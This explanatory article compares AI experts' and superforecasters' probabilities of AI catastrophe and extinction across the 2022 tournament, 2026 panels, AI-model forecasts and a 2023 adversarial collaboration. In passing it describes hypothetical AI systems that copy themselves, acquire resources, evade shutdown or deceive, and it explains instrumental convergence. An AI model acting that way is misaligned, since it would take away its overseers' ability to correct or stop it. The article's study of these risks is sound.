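# Why AI experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk, and whether to trust the more confident side

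## What is the disagreement, and what does it mean to be confident?

For some years researchers have been asking people to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. People who study AI, or the risks from it, tend to give higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records of predicting world events. The best-known comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

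Those figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different expert panel about a milder outcome, an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The older figures are still useful for understanding the disagreement because both groups answered the same question under the same rules, and their answers differed by a factor of about eight.

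A natural shortcut for someone with no view of their own is to believe the side that seems more confident, but it is not obvious which side that is.

### How people come to be called experts or superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began sponsoring in 2011. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning group's methods. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into elite teams. These were the first superforecasters,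 and in the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin. Newcomers can still earn the title. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the project, lists the requirements as "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality." A superforecaster is therefore someone selected for accurate past forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions within about a year.

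Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge and work experience, without first scoring their predictions. To recruit them for the 2022 tournament, the organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, according to a passage of the tournament report that readers quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers ended up with 80 experts, 32 of them on AI. Other studies use different criteria. *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's current panel, which began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. An "AI expert" may therefore be a machine-learning professor in one survey and a labour economist in the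 next, and the label means only that the person has professional knowledge of AI or AI risk by that study's criteria.

The same person can be both a superforecaster and an expert, since people earn the first title through their forecasting record and the second through their career. Peter McCluskey entered the 2022 tournament as a superforecaster, was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning.

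"Experts against superforecasters" is also shorthand for a difference between two medians, and the labels don't sort people neatly by opinion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a follow-up project between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* records that the sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Some forecasters with strong records lean the other way. A commenter on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose published AI risk estimates of September 2022 were much higher than the superforecasters' median. On Metaculus, an online prediction platform open to anyone, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage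 points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That is close to the experts' figure from 2022.

### Probability, odds and scores

The 3% here is a degree of belief, because there is no record of advanced AI wiping out civilisations from which to calculate a frequency. A person who gives 3% thinks the event is as likely as drawing a black ball from a bag of 100 balls, three of them black. For 0.38%, the bag would hold 1,000 balls, about four of them black.

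The same belief can be written as odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 3% is 0.03 divided by 0.97, or about 1 to 32. Odds are useful near zero because they make differences between small probabilities easier to see. The two medians are only 2.6 percentage points apart, but their odds are about 1 to 32 and 1 to 262.

Forecasting tournaments usually grade such numbers with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer and adds the squares. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. If someone says 90% and the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Saying 50% yields 0.5 either way. Compared with that, a strong forecast improves the score when it is right but worsens it by more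 when it is wrong, so forecasters who want a low score do best to state the probability they really believe.

A good average score depends on two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events they put at 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Mellers and colleagues, who call discrimination "resolution", describe calibration as "appropriate humility" and discrimination as "appropriate decisiveness".

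Suppose 20 out of 100 events occur. One forecaster says 20% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but she has told her listeners nothing about which events to expect, and her average Brier score is 0.32 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives 20 of the events an 80% chance, and 16 of them occur. He gives the other 80 events a 5% chance, and 4 of them occur. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is 0.14 because he was willing to move away from the average and knew when to do so. If he had moved away from it without knowing when to, he would have scored worse than she did. Real forecasters make this mistake. In the geopolitical tournament, forecasts of 100% made early in the forecasting period came true only about 70% of the time.

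These measures are of little use for the extinction question itself. Calibration is measured across many forecasts, and human extinction is a single event. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity goes extinct. If humanity is still here in 2100, the 3% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.0018 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00003, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

### Three senses of confidence

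People may call a forecaster confident if they give an extreme number, refuse to change their estimate, or sound certain. A forecaster can have one of these traits without the others, and this happens more often than one might expect.

The simplest kind of confidence to define is an extreme probability, meaning one far from 50% in either direction. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance is as confident as someone who gives it 99.9%, because the first is 99.9% sure it won't happen.

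Being confident in a probability can also mean that new evidence would barely change it. A person might give a 50% chance of heads to a coin she has tossed a thousand times, and a 50% chance of winning to a tennis player she has never heard of, whose opponent is equally unknown to her. Ten more tosses would hardly change the first estimate, but a rumour of an injury would shift the second. Some stated probabilities of extinction are very unstable. In a survey of the public run alongside the 2022 tournament, the median estimate fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An answer that changes this much with the wording hardly reflects a belief. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's own participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and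 superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but the organisers had not tested that.

People with extreme estimates are sometimes more willing to change them than people with moderate ones. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described the 2023 follow-up project. The sceptics there put the risk at about 0.1%, but said they would raise it tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut off. (They gave such a finding about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.) Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started with a 33% chance of extinction from AI. After reading that both groups in the tournament were well below that, he came down to 20–25% and wrote that he couldn't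 get himself any lower. His odds fell from 1:2 to between 1:3 and 1:4, a smaller change than the one the sceptics said they would make. The comparison is loose, because other people's opinions are weaker evidence than a test result would be, and the sceptics were only predicting how they would react.

Confidence can also mean tone, which doesn't always match the number a person gives. Mellers and colleagues open their paper with a scene from the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, in which the head of the CIA asks his staff whether Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. The deputy director says 60%. The officer who has spent years on the search says 100%, then lowers it to 95% "because I know how certainty freaks you guys out", but adds that it is still a hundred. People can also give an extreme probability in a modest tone. When Karger presented the tournament's results, he cautioned that researchers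 do not yet know how to elicit very low probabilities well, and that the true risks might be higher or lower than anyone's figure. He was talking about an estimate of 0.38%, which is very confident in the first sense.

### How bold is a small number?

We can measure how far a probability is from 50% by counting how many times the odds against it double, starting from even odds. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely in a world where humanity survives AI as in one where it does not, then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, the odds of extinction go from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2. A second independent piece of the same strength makes them 1 to 4. Five pieces make them 1 to 32, about where the median AI expert was in 2022, and eight make them 1 to 256, about where the median superforecaster was.

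The same standard applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites two researchers as the ends of the range of estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, holds that it is effectively zero. Both are AI experts by any reasonable definition, so the most confident people on each side include experts.

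| Probability of disaster | Odds | Doublings from even odds | Who has been near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1 to 832 | 9.7 | sceptics in the 2023 project |
| 0.38% | 1 to 262 | 8.0 | median superforecaster, 2022 |
| 3% | 1 to 32 | 5.0 | median AI expert, 2022 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 1.6 | concerned group in the 2023 project |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.2 | (for comparison) |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | Yampolskiy |

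The rows do not all concern the same event, since an existential catastrophe can include outcomes short of extinction, and Yampolskiy's figure has no date, but the pattern is still clear. A 95% estimate of disaster from AI is only about half as far from even odds as the median superforecaster's 0.38%, though most listeners would consider anyone who gave it a zealot. Even 99% is less extreme than 0.38%. An estimate of "effectively zero" can't be placed in the table because no finite number of doublings reaches zero. By this measure, the sceptics are making the bolder claim, and people who say 25%, who are usually thought of as alarmists, are claiming very little.

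Sceptics reasonably reply that even odds are a strange place to start. A given lottery ticket may have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, which is twenty doublings from even, and nobody thinks that estimate is bold. Good forecasters start from how often similar events have happened, not from 50%. One question in the geopolitical tournament was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian within four months. The best performers began at about 20%, because that was how often such things had happened before. On this view, a low number for extinction may simply be a starting estimate, made before hearing a convincing argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* attaches the superforecasters' 0.38% to a scenario it labels "Nothing Ever Changes", which is a cautious assumption for most predictions of upheaval.

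If the reply is right, boldness should be measured from a sensible starting point, and who is bolder depends on where that is. If it is 0.01%, the median superforecaster's estimate is about five doublings above it and the median expert's is about eight, so the expert is making the stronger claim and needs the stronger argument. If it is 10%, both estimates are below it, the expert's by about two halvings and the superforecaster's by about five, so the superforecaster needs the stronger argument. The two are equally far from a starting point of about 1.1%. The expert is bolder if the starting point is lower than that, and the superforecaster is bolder if it is higher.

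The two sides stay three doublings apart throughout, a factor of eight, so either one side reads the evidence as eight times stronger than the other does, or they started from different estimates. We can't tell from the arithmetic which is true, or what the starting estimate should be. That estimate depends on which past events, if any, resemble building machines more capable than people.

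## How far apart are the experts and the forecasters today?

The factor of eight comes from a single tournament in 2022. Researchers have since asked related questions of larger panels of people and, from September 2026, of AI models. Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about how fast AI will advance, and on some questions the superforecasters expect more progress than the experts do. Whether their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have also moved closer is harder to tell, because the choice of respondents and the wording of the question can change the answer by as much as the gap between the two groups.

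### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on various risks. Some older accounts swap the last two figures, including the summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, even though its own table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

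The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and finally showed each team the arguments of another. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout and had to write down their reasons.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to do it. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people whose predictions came closest earned the best scores. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other participants forecast better. These are the medians for AI, as Hadshar reports them:

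| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters varies greatly. It is widest for the nearest dates and narrows for later ones. For 2100, most of the disagreement about extinction comes from disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives the implied chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in four for the experts and a little under one in five for the superforecasters.

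Months of argument did little to bring the groups together, but the gap narrowed when a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world as deeply as that would. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the same people's median of 0.225% for extinction from AI without the assumption. The experts' median went from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians on the same assumption were 3% and 7%, a little over a factor of two apart. The comparison is loose because the later question did not specify AI as the cause, but it suggests that part of the 2022 gap was about when powerful AI would arrive.

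Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' overall 0.38%. This favours the sceptics if people who are good at predicting their colleagues are also good at predicting the world. But that top fifth was only five experts. And the superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting one another, since both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may just have known what their friends thought.

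Despite the forecasters' low estimates of AI risk, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

### Where the two groups stand in 2026

The best current source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members in monthly "waves". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts, and the institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures don't assume any particular pace of AI progress.

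In 2022, the AI experts estimated 0.35%, 5% and 12%. LEAP recruited different people, including economists and others who don't specialise in AI risk, so we can't conclude from this comparison that experts have become less worried.

It is unclear whether the gap on catastrophe has survived, because the institute's published highlights of Wave 9 give no superforecaster median to compare with the experts' 5%. If the superforecasters still held their 2022 view of 2.13%, the gap for 2100 would be a factor of 2.3, down from nearly six. In ratio terms, 5% is almost exactly midway between the two groups' 2022 medians, and the same is true of the new expert figure for 2050. A large part of the old gap may therefore have come from which experts the organisers recruited.

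The two groups' estimates are even closer for all dangers combined. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median LEAP expert now says 10%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were a bigger threat than AI and put the nuclear risk at 4%, whereas the LEAP experts put the risk from AI at 5%, half of their total.

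The Forecasting Research Institute has published both groups' answers on AI progress and lesser harms, and on those questions the superforecasters no longer look like the sceptical side. The figures below come from Wave 9 and from Wave 8, which the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes.

| Question, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
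| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Year AGI arrives, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Mean expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 |

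The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the non-physical work in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100, and the AGI dates in the table apply only if that happens. Allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' even-odds date from 2050 to the second half of the 2050s.

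The impact scale is the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute first asked the question in summer 2025 and repeated it nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, so the gap between them shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from technology of the decade in 2025 to technology of the century in 2026, which was also the most common choice among experts.

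Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the longest tasks an AI can complete, with length defined as the time a task takes a human expert. In Wave 8, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, and it managed three hours and six minutes.

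Experts and forecasters can agree about AI progress and accidents but still disagree about catastrophe. An event that kills a tenth of humanity would take about sixteen million times as many lives as one that kills 50 people. Expecting a higher chance of a serious accident also doesn't mean being gloomier overall. 70% of superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts. Someone can expect powerful AI in the 2040s, a lethal accident on the way and a good outcome in the end. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the written reasons in Wave 9 show that optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of the world. In 2022 much of the argument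 was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. The two groups' AGI dates are now three years apart, so the dispute must be mainly about what happens after it arrives.

### A panel of risk specialists

Specialists in AI risk have given much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to weapons, the panel divided its probabilities among five levels of harm that might occur in the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure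 was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even if people took practical precautions.

Most of the gap between the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 and the figure of 21.5% comes from the definition of "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues used the word for more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or vast damage to things like democratic norms, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify without killing anyone. LEAP's smaller harm event is a fairer comparison because it has the same $100 billion threshold. The median LEAP expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031.

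Some real difference probably remains. The 16% is lower than the 21.5%, even though it covers every way AI might do the damage and an event can qualify with only 50 deaths, while the 21.5% is for one risk among 24. But the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and LEAP's are medians. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line.

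People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out such details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or harm "that could kill millions", but omitted the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues write that the 2022 tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the median for the AI experts alone.

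### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. It reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

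On 10 September the models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two figures are more than double those of the LEAP experts. All three are close to what the AI experts said in 2022, which may be a coincidence. But the models have access to published surveys, in training and through search, so their forecasts could partly reflect those surveys, and it would be unwise to treat AIRO as independent evidence.

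The models' estimates for 2050 differ too. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median can also shift within weeks. For example, the economist Tim Harford reported a figure below 5% for 2050 in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for taking these forecasts seriously rests on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. Some of the test's questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and conflict records, and the rest come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events in the news. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that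 if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-platform questions, which no AI system had done before.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had already objected to claims about the benchmark. Earlier in 2026 the institute had reported that superforecasters were the group most "bullish" about automated forecasting, because their median prediction had AI beating the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) replied that many of the same people had written that an early win for AI wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024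 and the AI systems were answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or finance, where having more data helps a machine. And if the institute tests many systems every two weeks, one of them will eventually get ahead by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest, and one of its points, that superforecasters were far ahead on the prediction-platform questions, is now out of date. The complaint about the old baseline is still valid. The institute itself lists it as a caveat and planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

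Most forecasters outside the institute now think AI systems forecast well. Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, doubted this a year earlier but now thinks they are close to human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it is still unclear how far this success carries over to other kinds. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 is very different from a traditional question. AIRO also relies on general-purpose models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind the top-ranked specialised systems.

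Even if an AI model matched superforecasters on short-range questions, its forecasts could not settle the disagreement about AI risk. The model would have shown the same skill that superforecasters have already shown, and the two sides dispute whether that skill helps with long-range questions about AI.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Some of the differences between surveys come from who chose to answer. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, before anyone had spoken, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but people who attend an event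 about AI and extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

The 2022 tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and nobody knows what the missing experts would have said. Losing even a few people can change the median in groups this small. The median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters, but 0.225% among the 78 who answered the survey after the tournament.

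Definitions complicate the comparison as much as recruitment does. If everyone lived but machines held all the power, that would count as disempowerment but not as an AI catastrophe in LEAP or AIRO. When researchers gave language models the 2023 survey question word for word, the answer was 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). That is not far from AIRO's 12.3% for 2100, but the 10% figure is for a different event and has no deadline.

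Individual researchers' public estimates are even more loosely defined. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from this year. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All three estimates are far above any panel's median, but only Hubinger's is an unconditional forecast with a deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview quoted in the same article, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

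A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree. The AI researchers with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Among the 88 superforecasters of 2022, the median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but the highest answer was 10%. That single answer is enough to raise the group's mean above one in a thousand, so the superforecasters' estimate is more than a thousand times higher if one uses the mean instead of the median.

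There is also reason to doubt figures as small as one in a million. Few people have a feel for the difference between that and one in a hundred thousand, and the public's answers in 2022 showed how much the format of a question can matter. The problem is worst for the near dates. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', the largest ratio in the tournament, but the estimates were only 0.02% and 0.0001%. If the superforecasters had answered 0.001% instead, the ratio would have been 20.

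Sometimes a published number looks like the probability of an event but measures something else. LEAP's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. An expert would answer 23% if she were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. She would also answer 23% if she saw a 23% chance of rapid progress so obvious that the whole panel would choose that scenario, and otherwise expected nobody to choose it.

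A reader who commented on *Introducing LEAP* compared the 23% to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which is not the same as a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the finding as a predicted share of panellists. The correction still matters for Wave 9, in which the experts gave separate risks for slow and rapid progress. Combining those risks into one figure requires knowing how likely each scenario is, which the 23% doesn't show.

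## Why did long discussion fail to bring them together?

Experts and superforecasters argued for months in the 2022 tournament and hardly changed their views. Some readers suspected that the discussion had been poor. Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants, perhaps even some of the AI experts, might never have encountered the case for AI risk before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb it. One participant recalled that the team chats had gone quiet as the tournament went on. If these critics were right, more time and better advocates should have brought the two sides closer.

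The Forecasting Research Institute tried long discussion in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and *Risk Analysis* published a later version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The two sides finished almost as far apart as they began, but they left a much clearer record of what they disagree about.

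### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and others came from the wider effective altruism community. Several had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

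The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both people on a call had to summarise the other's position and then look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

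The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
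| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that the group became more worried. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. The concerned group's median implied odds about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

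Persuasion explains only part of even this small change. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they now expected a better response from governments or society, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, so the lower estimate did not reflect much more optimism.

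The participants were not a fair sample of either side. The organisers wanted people who disagreed strongly, and they chose sceptics who still put the risk below 1% after the 2022 debates, so argument had already failed to move them. The funder's staff and their wider community helped to pick the other side. In a group of 11, one or two people changing their minds can also shift the median. The project is good evidence that well-informed people can stay far apart after long discussion, but we can't infer much from it about how far a typical superforecaster or AI researcher would move.

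### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, saying that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the evidence is mostly theoretical, and that people would probably notice the danger in time to act. The sceptics said the concerned side's best arguments were about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and the commercial incentives to be careless. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and not being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

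The match was not perfect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival also depends on many things going right. The omission is odd because this is the reverse of the sceptics' favourite argument, although only one concerned participant seems to have listed it in the survey.

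Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary, and "strong evidence" in their conclusion, that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them. But these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the subject, so they almost certainly knew the case for concern.

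Unfamiliarity may matter more among AI researchers at large. For the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI safety. Most were academics, and all had published peer-reviewed work or spent at least a year in a machine-learning role. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results table 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% had at most heard of it. By either figure, most of these experts didn't know one of the central ideas in the argument for AI risk.

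The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning about AI safety makes people worry, or that worried people learn about AI safety, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers. The 2023 project is a better test of whether learning the ideas is enough to make people worry, because its sceptics did learn them. One said that discussions had raised their estimate of the risk posed by instrumental convergence to 4%, but they later cut their overall estimate because they expected regulation to slow the technology down. They started at 3% and finished at 2%.

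### How to score a crux

If the two sides understood each other, perhaps they disagreed because they made different predictions about the next few years. In that case, their views should converge as the results come in, and it should be possible to identify in advance which events would cause this. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for such events, called cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The likelihood they gave to a catastrophe if the event didn't happen can be calculated from their other estimates.

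The researchers scored each question in two ways. The *value of information* is how much the answer would change one person's estimate, on average. If U is the existential catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the formula is:

Value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

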